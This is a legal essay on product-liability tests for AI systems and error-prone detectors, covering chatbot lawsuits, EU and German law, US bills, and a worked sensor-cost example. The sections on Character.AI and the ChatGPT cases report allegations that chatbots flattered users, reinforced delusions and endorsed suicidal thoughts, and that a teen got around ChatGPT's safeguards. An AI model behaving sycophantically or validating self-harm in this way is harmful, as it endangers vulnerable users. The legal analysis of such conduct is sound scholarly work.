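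A lawyer who cites this kind of theorem should check how it defines an error. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version, by two of the same authors, a fact is a statement that could appear in the training documents. A model trained on Wikipedia would then be hallucinating if it wrote a true sentence that Wikipedia lacks, even though a court would care whether the sentence was true.

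### What it costs to say "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues say that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Anyone could build a system that never invents anything by having it look up answers to a fixed list of questions, do arithmetic with a calculator, and otherwise reply "I don't know". But a court would probably reject it as an alternative design, because it could not do most of what people use a chatbot for. New York's courts rejected light cigarettes as an alternative to regular ones on similar grounds. A claimant would do better to propose a version of the same chatbot that says "I don't know" more often.

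The paper blames the industry's tests for the fact that models don't abstain more. Of ten popular benchmarks the authors examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". A model loses nothing by guessing on such a test, so developers who want high scores end up with models that guess. The authors propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target, t. A correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

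p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For a target of 90 percent, a wrong answer costs nine points.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot gets 1,000 questions. It has a 98 percent chance of being right on each of 700 questions, 70 percent on each of another 200, and 30 percent on each of the last 100.

| Confidence needed to answer | Right answers | Wrong answers | Questions declined |
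|---|---|---|---|
| None | 856 | 144 | 0 |
| 50 percent | 826 | 74 | 100 |
| 90 percent | 686 | 14 | 300 |

Raising the target from 50 to 90 percent prevents 60 wrong answers but loses 140 right ones. The change is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than two and a third times as much harm as a right one does good. That is probably true for questions about drug doses, but perhaps not for questions about film plots. A claimant hurt by a wrong dose could therefore propose a higher target for medical questions alone.

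This assumes that the model's confidence is accurate. Base models are often well calibrated, but a graph OpenAI published for GPT-4 shows that calibration got worse after the later stages of training. An expert witness would have to test how well abstention worked in the product that was sold.

For some errors, the alternative design is a better model. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many times the letter D appears in "DEEPSEEK". In ten tries, it answered either 2 or 3. DeepSeek's R1 model, which works through a problem in writing before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted 1. A claimant could point to R1 much as the Mercers pointed to the combination smoke detector that BRK already sold. The company would reply that the longer reasoning takes more time and computing power.

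A developer can also ask the model the same question several times and compare the answers. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday in three attempts, which suggests it was guessing. By 2023, the year of Riehl's conversation, researchers had described ways to detect hallucinations from such inconsistencies. The accusation against Walters did not come up again the next day, so such a check might well have caught it.

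The check would be less useful to Starbuck, because even a second company's model might have confirmed the error. On four different days, Google's AI falsely linked him to the January 6, 2021, attack on the US Capitol. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), he had earlier sued Meta because its chatbot made the same false claim, though he later dropped the case. Both models may have made the error because they had learned from similar text.

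The randomness that makes this check possible also makes causation harder to prove. Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so replaying a conversation once through an alternative design proves little. An expert would have to replay it many times and report how often the alternative avoided the harmful reply.

### Character.AI as a product

Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son died by suicide in 2024 after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, a chatbot app. She sued its maker, Character Technologies, in federal court in Florida. The company argued that the app was a service, but in May 2025 the court held that it was a product for purposes of her claims because they focused on specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

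The ruling covers claims that arise from defects in the app, but not those that arise from the ideas or expressions in it. For example, Garcia's complaints that the app did not confirm users' ages or let them exclude indecent content are about design. A claim that a character expressed a harmful opinion would be about ideas. The distinction is harder to apply to a model trained to agree with its users, because the training is a design choice but does its harm through what the chatbot says. A safeguard's miss rate is easier to classify, because a filter that fails to recognize a child in crisis is faulty whatever opinions the chatbot expresses.

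Garcia proposed an age check and a content filter, neither of which requires a more accurate model. These proposals resemble the geofence in the Tesla case because they limit who uses the system and what it may do. Under *Aubin*, she did not have to propose an alternative design.

Character Technologies also argued that its users had a First Amendment right to receive the chatbot's output as speech. The court let the company assert its users' rights but was not prepared to hold, at that stage, that the output was protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury considered whether the app was defective or whether Garcia's proposals would have saved her son.

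Other courts need not follow the decision, and courts have disagreed about whether social media platforms are products. National Law Review contrasts a California state judge, who found Facebook more like a service, with a federal judge in the same state, who asked whether each disputed feature was a product. Some pending bills would settle the question by declaring AI systems to be products.

### The ChatGPT cases in California

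In February 2026 the California Superior Court in San Francisco coordinated twelve lawsuits against OpenAI as JCCP 5431. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave people information about how to harm themselves. They say OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequate safety testing, and they blame its "sycophantic design", meaning its tendency to agree with and flatter users.

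*Raine v. OpenAI* is the best known of the ChatGPT cases. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in August 2025, four months after their sixteen-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They allege that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but the conversations continued. If so, the safeguard detected the problem but did not respond effectively. Similarly, George McGee's Tesla recorded his 23 strikeouts but did not restrict his use of Autopilot.

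The Raines want OpenAI to verify users' ages, give parents controls, refuse requests about methods of self-harm, and end a conversation automatically when self-harm comes up. The last proposal is the most open to challenge. Ending the conversation might cut someone in crisis off from the only help they were willing to use, and it would interrupt nurses, novelists and worried friends. OpenAI could reduce that harm by passing the most serious cases to a trained person and showing a crisis line in the rest. The plaintiffs would then have to show that people could review enough of those cases quickly enough.

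OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death. It says that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he broke the terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The terms-of-use argument is weak if many teenagers foreseeably get around the safeguards. The causation argument is more serious, because the family must show that a different design would probably have changed the outcome.

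OpenAI also calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. National Law Review expects AI companies to invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for publishing what other people write. That defense fits a chatbot less well than a social network, because the company's own model writes the replies. As of May 2026, the coordinated cases had not resolved these questions.

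The same article suggests that language models may not fit the usual analysis of alternative designs, because no programmer wrote the harmful reply. It quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, as saying that nobody knows precisely why a model chooses certain words. A claimant who says that OpenAI should have trained the model differently would therefore find it hard to prove how a retrained model would have answered. This difficulty matters much less if the claimant proposes an age check or a separate filter, which, like the extra sensors proposed for the BMW, would not depend on fixing the original component.

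In August 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and could degrade over a long conversation. Claimants can use this acknowledgment as the Autopilot plaintiffs used Tesla's manual. A company that knows its safeguards weaken as a conversation gets longer can limit long conversations about suicide, or have a separate model check each reply while seeing only the latest messages. That model might miss a danger that had built up gradually, so it would have to supplement the original safeguards rather than replace them.

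### OpenAI's own failure rates

In October 2025 OpenAI published estimates of how often its models gave undesirable replies in such conversations. It assembled more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm and had automated graders score the models' replies against its own definition of good behavior. The previous version of GPT-5 gave undesirable replies in 23 percent of cases, and an updated version did so in 9 percent. In conversations involving psychosis, mania and similar problems, the share fell from 73 to 8 percent.

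A claimant could present these figures as admissions that the older model often failed and that OpenAI was able to fix much of the problem within months. But OpenAI chose the conversations because they were difficult, so the figures do not show how often ChatGPT fails in ordinary use. An undesirable reply is also not necessarily dangerous. It might be sympathetic but fail to suggest professional help. A company can fall short of its own goal and still argue that its product is reasonably safe, as with Honda's specification for false stops.

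OpenAI also asked clinicians to judge replies from its new model and from GPT-4o, the older model that Adam Raine had used. They found 52 percent fewer undesirable replies about suicide and self-harm from the new model, and 39 percent fewer about psychosis, mania and similar problems. The difference could matter in proving causation, because a new model that removes 52 percent of failures would probably have avoided any particular one, though only just, while one that removes 39 percent probably would not have.

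In a case about a particular death, those averages are only a starting point. An expert could replay the conversations through the newer model, and the result might be far above or below 52 percent. A better reply might also not have prevented the death. The clinicians agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time about which replies were desirable, so OpenAI could argue that a disputed reply was acceptable.

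The timing also helps OpenAI, because Adam Raine died in April 2025, about six months before the updated model came out. His parents would have to show that a comparable improvement was feasible while he was using ChatGPT. The speed of the later work is some evidence that it was, especially if OpenAI's records show that the work could have started sooner. OpenAI would find it hard to argue that the technology had not been ready if the improvement came mainly from consulting clinicians and writing clearer guidelines, but its defense would be much stronger if the improvement depended on the more capable GPT-5.

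## Statutes and proposals that define defect for AI

The federal court in Megan Garcia's case had to decide whether a chatbot app was a product before it could consider the app's design. Legislators can settle that question in a sentence, as the European Union has now done, but it is harder for them to specify how many errors a product may make. Neither the EU legislation nor the AI liability bills drafted in the United States set a numerical limit on error rates, as aviation regulations do, so judges and juries will still have to decide whether one miss in 10,000 is too many.

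### Software as a product in the EU

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 directive applied in the European cases on blood, hips and pacemakers. It covers products placed on the market after December 8, 2026, and the 1985 directive still covers older products. An update can bring an older product under the new directive if it changes the product substantially, for example by making it more dangerous and altering its performance in a way the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee.

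In the EU, software is now a product whether it runs on a device, over a network or as a subscription service, and a company that develops an AI system is its manufacturer. OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in the California cases, but ChatGPT would still count as a product under the EU rules. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody develops or supplies it as part of a business.

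Information is not a product, however. In the preamble, the European Parliament and Council exclude the content of media files and e-books. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong drug dose is also just information, citing a 2021 ruling in which the EU Court of Justice held that a bad health tip did not make a newspaper a defective product. The injured person would answer that the defect lies in the software that generated the dose. The injured person's argument seems stronger to the extent that they can point to a missing safeguard and not only to the wrong dose.

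Only people, not companies, can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for work, or loss of private data. It would not have let Mark Walters sue over harm to his reputation or the Honda owners recover what they overpaid.

### What people are entitled to expect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including nine that the article lists. Among these are the product's labeling and instructions, its reasonably foreseeable use, any ability to keep learning after sale, the safety rules that apply to it, and any recall.

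The last item on the list matters most for a detector. If a product's very purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account "any failure of the product to fulfil that purpose". The preamble's example is a smoke alarm, but a gun detector, an emergency brake or the hazard detector would presumably qualify too. Every miss is a failure to fulfil that purpose, including the one in 10,000 that the maker expected.

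It is uncertain how much weight a court will give that failure. If it were decisive, the detector company would pay for every injury that a miss causes, which is the enterprise liability that Keating favors. But it is only one circumstance among many, and the Bundesgerichtshof has held that patients could not expect ceramic hip linings never to break. A court will more likely treat the miss as a reason to look closely at the error rate. The item also covers only misses, so someone hurt by a false alarm has to rely on the general test.

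The list includes neither the feasibility of a cross-check nor its cost. The 1985 directive didn't mention them either, which left room for two English judges to disagree about avoidability. German courts will probably keep asking whether a safer design was ready for production, unless the EU Court of Justice stops them. If the detector company left out an inexpensive second sensor that its competitors were already using, it would struggle to persuade a judge that people were not entitled to expect one. The company gets some help from a rule that a product is not defective merely because a better one exists or comes out later, so its own update that halves the misses is not an admission that the previous version was defective.

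If no cross-check was possible, the injured person can still argue that the product was defective, because the directive does not require proof of an alternative design. The company can't defeat that argument by printing the error rate on the box. According to the European Parliament and Council, warnings do not make an otherwise defective product safe, and a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behavior remains liable for the harm that behavior causes. A company whose detector has a residual error has to show that people are not entitled to expect better, probably by comparing the detector with what they would use without it.

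### Evidence and presumptions

Someone who sues over a missed hazard must still prove the defect, the damage and the link between them. But once they have presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, the court must order the company to disclose the relevant evidence it holds, as far as is necessary and proportionate. The court can also require the company to compile existing evidence into a new document and present it clearly. For example, a table of misses by time of day, drawn from the company's test results, would show whether the misses cluster at dusk.

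Courts must presume that the product was defective in any of three situations:

- the company fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the harm in question;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in ordinary use. A detector that misses a pedestrian directly ahead in daylight might also qualify, but one that misses a pedestrian in fog probably wouldn't, because the preamble describes cases in which nobody disputes that there is a defect.

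A further presumption applies if proof would be excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then only has to show that a defect is likely, or that it is a likely cause of the harm. The preamble gives machine learning as an example of complexity that can justify this presumption, and the claimant does not have to explain how the system works. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

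Disclosure rules and presumptions of defect help more when the facts are unknown than when the error rate is known. If the company has disclosed its test report, both sides know that the detector misses one hazard in 10,000, and they disagree about whether that is acceptable. A presumption of defect does not settle this, because the company can rebut it by showing that the detector was as safe as people were entitled to expect.

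The directive's rules on causation could matter more. If a claimant proves a defect, the court presumes that it caused the damage when the damage is typical of that kind of defect. In Tennessee, Antonyous Henin's case against Omnilert could fail if the chance that a better system would have saved him was only 41 percent. Under the directive, a court that found the software defective might presume causation, and Omnilert would then have to prove, for example, that no camera had a clear view of the gun.

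The company also cannot reduce what it owes a victim by pointing to someone else's mistake. Under Article 13, a third party's contribution doesn't lower the manufacturer's liability, although the victim's own fault can. On the Miami jury's figures, Tesla would have owed Naibel Benavides Leon's family and Dillon Angulo all of the roughly $130 million in compensation instead of $43 million. It could then have sought a contribution from George McGee. (The directive does not provide for the punitive damages that made up most of the award.)

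### Why a measured error rate is not an undiscoverable risk

The directive keeps the development risks defense, which Izquierdo Grau calls one of the pillars of product liability law in *Development risks defence in the digital age*. As in the BMW case, a company using the defense must prove that the most advanced accessible knowledge could not have revealed the defect, regardless of what the company itself knew.

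A company that measured its detector's miss rate before sale has discovered the risk, as its test report shows. It might argue that it didn't know which hazards the detector would miss, but the English blood authorities made a similar argument and lost.

A better argument is that the company knew the average error rate but not how the errors were distributed. Suppose its tests showed one miss in 10,000 overall, and nobody noticed that the misses were concentrated on people in wheelchairs. If that concentration is the defect, the company was unaware of it. But it could have found the pattern by sorting its test results by type of pedestrian or by testing with more wheelchair users, and existing science allows both.

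Proving that nobody could have lowered the rate does not help either, because the defense covers only defects that were impossible to discover. A residual error is usually easy to discover, even though it could not have been prevented. The company has to make its argument about prevention under Article 7, when the court decides whether there was a defect.

The relevant period now also includes the time after sale when the product remains under the manufacturer's control. A company keeps control for as long as it can send updates. It cannot escape liability by proving that the defect arose after sale if the cause was an update or the lack of one needed to keep the product safe. If field reports show in the second year that the detector fails in snow, the company could be liable for an accident in the third.

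The defense would still cover a new kind of failure that no existing test could have revealed, at least until someone found a way to test for it.

### Germany's new law and its critics

A directive sets out what member states' own laws must provide. Article 3 of this one bars them from adopting stricter or more lenient rules unless the directive itself allows it. The German government's bill of February 2026, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (Bundesregierung, 2026), was the country's first full reform of product liability since 1989. Januschewsky (2026) reports in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the Bundestag passed the new law on October 8 and that it appeared in the Federal Law Gazette on October 27. It applies from December 9.

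By December 4, Austria still had only a ministry's draft, according to Januschewsky, and the government had not yet sent parliament a bill. If a country misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company, though national judges must interpret existing law to fit the directive as far as they can.

German business groups objected most to the rules on evidence. In a German civil case, a party ordinarily has little duty to hand over documents that help its opponent. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, argued in its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2025) that mandatory disclosure contradicts basic principles of German civil procedure and would force companies to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against fishing expeditions. BDI (2026),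 the federation of German industry, warned of abusive lawsuits and asked for stronger trade secret protection. It also objected to the removal of liability limits. Germany had capped a maker's liability for injuries from one defect at €85 million, and the directive forbids such caps.

The EU's lawmakers addressed some of these objections. A claimant must show that the claim is plausible before requesting disclosure, and judges can restrict access to hearings and redact secrets from documents. The main reason for disclosure is unusually strong for trained models, because an injured person has no other way to learn the error rate. The objection about paperwork is weaker for a company that measured the rate for its own purposes, although a small developer may well find it expensive to sort years of test data for a court.

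The business groups disagreed about whether Germany's draft went beyond the EU's requirements. Insurers, in GDV's *Stellungnahme zum Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, welcomed the draft and saw it as adding nothing to those requirements, while DIHK complained that it did. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, expects courts will have to decide when a software error justifies compensation.

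### The alternative design in the AI LEAD Act

The main American proposal, the AI LEAD Act (*S. 2937*, 2025), stays much closer to the 1998 Restatement. Senator Dick Durbin introduced it in the US Senate on September 29, 2025, and it went to the Judiciary Committee. It will lapse unless it passes before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

The bill classifies AI systems as products and makes their developers liable for careless design, careless warnings, breach of an express warranty, and distributing a product in an unreasonably dangerous defective condition. Its design-defect provision copies section 2(b) almost word for word, so the claimant must prove a reasonable alternative design.

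If the detector company left out a feasible cross-check, the known error rate would help the claimant just as it would in a state that already follows section 2(b). The claimant would still have to prove that the cross-check was feasible.

Even if no cross-check was feasible, the bill still allows a design to be found defective if it is "manifestly unreasonable". The bill does not define the phrase, which comes from the Restatement's comment about the exploding cigar. A judge would probably read it the same way and require both low usefulness and great danger. A working hazard detector would be too useful to meet that test, but a chatbot in a toy that often urged small children to hurt themselves might meet it.

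The bill also contains a version of the malfunction doctrine. A jury may infer a defect if the incident was of a kind that ordinarily results from a defect and was not solely the result of other causes. A company whose system has a residual error rate would reply that some misses ordinarily occur without any defect.

The drafters may have left another way to sue over a residual error, perhaps by accident. They attached the alternative-design requirement to the first of the four claims, careless design. But the requirement is for products alleged to be "unreasonably dangerous", a phrase from the fourth claim, strict liability, which applies even if the developer took all possible care. Read literally, the requirement does not cover the fourth claim, so a judge could borrow the definition of "unreasonably dangerous" from section 402A and ask what an ordinary consumer would expect.

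Another judge might conclude that Congress meant the requirement to cover all design claims, since lawyers would otherwise avoid it by choosing strict liability. That reading makes more sense as policy but fits the bill's cross-references less well. For a company with an error that nobody could prevent, the outcome of the case might depend on which reading the court adopts.

Developers can object that the bill would give them little certainty, despite the promise of predictable outcomes in its findings. It would displace state law only where the two conflict, and would leave states free to enforce stronger protections. It would also apply to harm that occurred before it became law if the lawsuit began afterward. Supporters can answer that a federal minimum is still useful in states where judges might not treat software as a product. Injured people can object that they would have to design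 a better AI system. But they could use American pretrial disclosure rules to help them, and could recover their lawyers' fees if they won.

### A model bill for frontier models

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for tighter control of powerful AI, published *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* (Tsalidis), a model bill for state legislatures. The bill would make a frontier model a product and its developer the manufacturer, but it has no force unless a state enacts it. It excludes models built for a single task in a constrained setting, so it would not cover the hazard detector.

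It would cover a general-purpose model doing the same job. Suppose a factory connects such a model to its cameras and lets it stop a press when a worker reaches inside. The developer knows that the model misjudges one such image in 10,000. A court would start with the state's existing tests for a defect, including any requirement of an alternative design, and then consider three other groups of factors.

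The first group concerns control, meaning whether a person could understand, direct and override the model well enough to have prevented the harm. A control does little to prevent harm if people cannot use it in realistic conditions, as Boeing's simulator tests and Tesla's steering-wheel sensor illustrate. The second group covers safety and security protocols, such as protection against foreseeable misuse, monitoring after release and documentation of known limitations. The third group covers testing before release. A court would ask whether the tests were rigorous and independent enough, and whether the developer recorded any decision to release the model despite a risk the developer had identified.

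If the developer could have built in a second check and did not, these factors strengthen the worker's case considerably. The record of the release decision would show that the developer knew the error rate and what it thought of the alternatives. If the developer instead told its customers about the error rate and instructed them to fit a light curtain (a beam that, when interrupted, stops the press), it would have a good argument that the factory was at fault for not fitting one.

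The bill is less clear about an error that no one could have prevented. Under Tsalidis's text, meeting the state of the art does not by itself rule out a defect if the model fell short on control, protocols or testing, though a developer that did well on all three could still rely on it. But a press can close faster than any supervisor can react, so a court might decide that the model lacked adequate human control and was therefore defective, even if nobody knew how to supply that control. The developer would reply that the bill also accepts limits set in advance for a model that works autonomously within a bounded domain.

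The same clause is fairly modest if "state of the art" means what other developers do, since some courts already refuse to treat industry practice as decisive. If the term means the best that anyone could achieve, the clause is much more radical and would conflict with New Jersey's defense for designs that had no feasible alternative. A legislature that adopts the bill should specify which meaning it intends.

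Developers would have to keep test results, incident reports and logs of the model's behavior for at least six years after release. If they cannot produce the records for the relevant period, the court may draw an adverse inference, meaning it assumes the missing records would have hurt the developer's case on that point. The judge may decline to draw this inference, whereas an EU court must presume a defect when a company withholds evidence. Unlike the EU rule, however, the inference also covers records that the developer never made.

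One serious objection to the bill is that it judges the developer's conduct as much as the product. Two identical models could get different verdicts because one company kept better files, which seems odd in a law about defective products. The reply in the bill's findings is that only the developer has the training data, test results and controls, so a court can hardly judge the model without asking how the developer used them.

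The other objection is to the word "understand". Nobody can fully explain why a large model produces a particular output, so a claimant could argue that every frontier model fails the first factor. The bill's factors do not dictate a result, and a sensible judge would probably ask whether operators had enough information to notice danger. A legislature could remove the doubt by replacing "understand" with "have enough information to notice danger".

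### Blaming the AI

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't defend itself by asserting that the AI caused the harm autonomously. It can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault. Air Canada made a similar argument to a Canadian tribunal in 2024, saying in effect that its website chatbot was responsible for its own wrong answer about fares, and lost.

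AB 316 does not define a defect, and it changes little for a company with a known error rate, partly because an error the company measured in advance is a poor example of a machine acting on its own. If the company left out a cross-check, the claimant can already argue that the design was at fault, and under *Barker* the company must justify that design. If no cross-check was available, the company can still argue under AB 316 that the benefits of its design outweigh the risks.

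Critics can fairly call such a law redundant, since judges were unlikely to accept the excuse. But it saves claimants from having to argue the point in every case, and it may matter more when an AI agent takes a long series of steps that nobody specifically ordered.

Tsalidis also bars the defense that a model acted unexpectedly or contrary to its design. In states that follow section 2(b), however, the claimant has to prove that the risk was foreseeable, so a developer could dispute foreseeability without raising a defense. If the error rate had been measured, the claimant could answer with the test results.

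### The American Law Institute's project

The American Law Institute, which published the Restatements, has been working since 2024 on *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*. Mark Geistfeld, a law professor at New York University, leads the drafting as the project's reporter. He has written about when a failure of an automated vehicle counts as a malfunction.

The Institute writes Restatements mainly for judges, to set out the law as courts apply it. It writes Principles largely for legislatures and agencies, in areas with little settled law, so their drafters are freer to recommend new rules. The drafters could keep the alternative-design requirement for known errors, or recommend compensation for errors that no design could have prevented. The text becomes the Institute's position only after its council and members approve it.

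Keating criticized the 1998 Restatement for presenting a new rule as a summary of the cases. That criticism does not apply to Principles, which do not have to summarize the cases. For the same reason, they may be less persuasive to a judge who wants to know what the law already is.

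## How one known error rate fares under each test

Legislators have left the tolerable error rate to the courts, so the result still depends on which legal test applies. The tests are easiest to compare when applied to the same example. The example here uses invented figures, which differ from those in the earlier hazard detector examples.

A company sells a camera-based detector that stops a vehicle when something is in the way. Vehicles with the detector meet 50 million hazards a year. It misses one in 10,000, or 5,000 a year, and 2 percent of those misses injure someone. The resulting 100 injuries cost $500,000 each, or $50 million a year. The company measured the miss rate before it sold the first detector.

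### Adding a second sensor

Suppose the company could have added a second sensor for $40 million a year. The vehicle would stop if either sensor reported a hazard, so the system would miss a hazard only if both sensors missed it. The second sensor would also cause needless stops, which would do $2.5 million of harm a year.

Tested alone, the second sensor misses one hazard in 100. But its value depends on what share of the camera's 5,000 misses it would also miss. If its errors are independent of the camera's, that share is 1 percent. If the two sensors tend to miss the same hazards, it could be much higher, say 40 percent.

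| | Misses 1% of what the camera misses | Misses 40% of what the camera misses |
|---|---|---|
| Misses left | 5,000 × 1% = 50 | 5,000 × 40% = 2,000 |
| Injuries left | 50 × 2% = 1 | 2,000 × 2% = 40 |
| Harm prevented | 99 × $500,000 = $49.5 million | 60 × $500,000 = $30 million |
| After harm from needless stops | $47 million | $27.5 million |
| After the sensor's cost | $7 million gain | $12.5 million loss |

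The sensor is worth adding in the first case but not in the second. If c is the share of the camera's misses that it catches, it pays for itself when

$50 million × c − $2.5 million > $40 million

or when c is above 85 percent.

A claimant's lawyer would dispute the $500,000 figure per injury. If an injury costs $750,000, the sensor that catches only 60 percent prevents $45 million of harm, or $42.5 million after subtracting the cost of needless stops, and is then worth adding. Jurors who have just met the injured person may well prefer the higher figure.

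The claimant must also prove causation, which can give the opposite result from the cost test. A sensor that catches 60 percent of the misses would probably have saved any given claimant, but it fails on cost. A cheaper one that catches 40 percent for $5 million a year would clearly be worth adding, but it probably would not have saved any given claimant. The company could therefore leave out the cheaper sensor and still win every case, unless a replay of the recording shows that the sensor would have caught the hazard in question.

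### Why two sensors miss the same things

The chance that both sensors miss a hazard is

P(both miss) = P(camera misses) × P(second misses, given that the camera missed)

If the second sensor misses 40 percent of the hazards the camera misses, both sensors miss one hazard in 25,000 (1/10,000 × 40/100). People often put the second sensor's ordinary miss rate, 1/100, in the last term instead. That gives one in a million, which is 40 times too low.

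Tests of the second sensor alone would hardly reveal the difference. It misses 500,000 hazards a year in either case, and the camera also misses 50 of those in one case and 2,000 in the bad case. The correlation coefficient, the usual measure of how closely two things go together, is only 0.04 in the bad case. That looks negligible, but the coefficient could not exceed 0.1 with miss rates this far apart.

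Fog could produce such a result without any direct link between the sensors. Suppose 250,000 of the 50 million hazards occur in fog, where the camera misses 4,000 and the second sensor misses half. In clear weather, the camera misses another 1,000 and the second sensor misses 0.75 percent of hazards. Even if the sensors' errors are independent within each kind of weather, both sensors miss the same 2,000 hazards in fog and about eight in clear weather, or 40 percent of the camera's 5,000 misses.

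The reliable test is to try the second sensor on hazards that the camera is known to have missed. Thirty recorded misses would be plenty, since the second sensor should miss about 12 of them in the bad case and probably none in the good one. But collecting 30 requires recording about 300,000 hazards with both sensors running. An outside expert can rarely do that, so the claimant may have to rely on the company's own data.

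Someone hurt by a needless stop would want the vehicle to stop only if both sensors agreed. As with smoke detectors, this cuts false alarms but adds misses, because one sensor's miss is now enough to prevent a stop. With independent errors, the total comes to

5,000 + 500,000 − 50 = 504,950 misses a year

and about 10,100 injuries costing $5 billion. The rule would make sense only if needless stops were doing harm on a similar scale.

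### What is left without a second sensor

If no second sensor was available when the company sold the detector, the claimant can still propose restricting its use. Fog accounts for 4,000 of the 5,000 misses and therefore 80 of the 100 injuries, so a vehicle that refused to run in fog would avoid $40 million of harm a year. That restriction would be a minor inconvenience for a delivery van that can wait an hour, but unacceptable for an ambulance. If instead the detector switched off in fog and the driver carried on, the change would help only if unaided drivers missed fewer than one hazard in 62.5, which is the camera's miss rate in fog.

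Abstention would mean slowing down whenever the detector's confidence is low, so it can't prevent misses in which the detector reports an empty road with high confidence. If half the misses are low-confidence ones and slowing down prevents all the resulting injuries, the saving is $25 million. But shadows and plastic bags may also trigger slowdowns. If that happens 100 million times a year, abstention saves money only if each slowdown costs less than 25 cents.

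Human review is too slow for this product. A vehicle moving at 10 meters per second covers 50 meters while a remote reviewer spends five seconds on an image. Review suits tasks that can wait, such as reading an X-ray. On the road, only the driver can react quickly enough, and the Autopilot case depended largely on how poorly the car checked that the driver was watching.

A warning about fog would cost almost nothing, but it would help only if the driver acted on it, and pedestrians would not see it.

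The remaining option is to withdraw the detector. If unaided drivers would miss one hazard in 2,000, they would miss 25,000 a year and injure 500 people, so withdrawal would add 400 injuries. If they would miss only one in 20,000, they would injure 50, and the detector is doing more harm than good, perhaps because drivers who have it stop looking.

### The result under each test

| Test | Sensor that catches 99% | Sensor that catches 60% | No second sensor |
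|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative design required | Probably defective | Probably not defective | Not defective, unless a restriction in fog was feasible |
| Open-ended risk-utility balancing | Probably defective | Uncertain | Probably not defective if drivers alone would do worse |
| Consumer expectations | Depends on the miss | Depends on the miss | Depends on the miss |
| German sequence | Probably defective | Uncertain | Sale probably allowed, with a warning about fog |

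Where the claimant must prove an alternative design, the table of costs above nearly decides the case. The main issue becomes the errors that the second sensor shares with the first. If nobody has tested for those errors, the party with the burden of proof loses. The claimant has that burden in Texas, and the company has it in California.

Open-ended balancing matters most in the last column, because it lets a jury consider whether the detector should have been on sale at all. Under the first assumption about drivers, the company would have a strong answer, since the detector prevents 400 injuries a year. Its more basic argument is that a miss, unlike an exploding bottle, involves a hazard that already existed, so the detector makes things worse only if someone relied on it. A claimant who can prove that drivers stopped looking therefore has a much better case than one who can prove only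 that the detector failed to help.

Under the consumer expectations test, the result is the same in every column because the second sensor is irrelevant. A claimant struck in daylight, directly in front of the vehicle, might win in any column, except under a statute like New Jersey's. A claimant struck in dense fog might lose even though the company left out an excellent sensor, and would then have to rely on a different test.

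In a German court, the shared errors would matter at the first step. The Austrian version of the rule in Spitzer requires a measure to appear suitable and sufficient to prevent the harm, and a sensor that fails in the same fog could be challenged as unsuitable or insufficient. But because a threat to life or health justifies more expense in Germany, judges there might require the weaker sensor even though it costs $12.5 million more than it saves, which the Hand formula would not allow. If no sensor was available, a company that knew about the fog problem could still be liable for failing to warn of it, even if the design itself passed.

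### Whether one miss is a malfunction

A claimant who cannot afford experts may prefer to argue that the detector simply malfunctioned. Ramakrishnan explains in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that the malfunction doctrine is product liability's counterpart to *res ipsa loquitur*, the negligence rule that lets a jury infer carelessness from the kind of accident. The malfunction doctrine gets the claimant to a jury, which may still find for the company.

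A single miss is stronger evidence of a flaw when a sound detector would rarely miss the same hazard. Suppose one detector in 1,000 leaves the factory with a bad lens and misses one hazard in 100, while the sound ones miss one in 10,000. Over 10 million hazards, the bad units miss 100 and the sound ones 999. Only about 9 percent of the misses come from a bad unit, so a single miss is weak evidence of a bad lens.

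Now suppose a sound detector misses only one in 10 million people standing directly ahead in daylight. Over 10 million such encounters, the bad units still miss 100 people and the sound ones miss about one, so 99 percent of these misses come from bad units. Jurors who infer a defect from a crude failure are therefore reasoning well, even when the product has a known error rate. If the company has the recording, it can test a sound unit on it. If that unit stops for the hazard, something was wrong with the first one, but if it also misses, the dispute is about the design.

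Casey (2019), in *Robot Ipsa Loquitur*, argues that such records let courts infer fault without finding a faulty line of code. His main example is a 2018 lawsuit by Oscar Nilsson, a motorcyclist who accused a self-driving Chevrolet Bolt itself of driving negligently. The two collided in San Francisco after the car began a lane change and then turned back. The police had blamed Nilsson. The case settled, so no court tested the argument.

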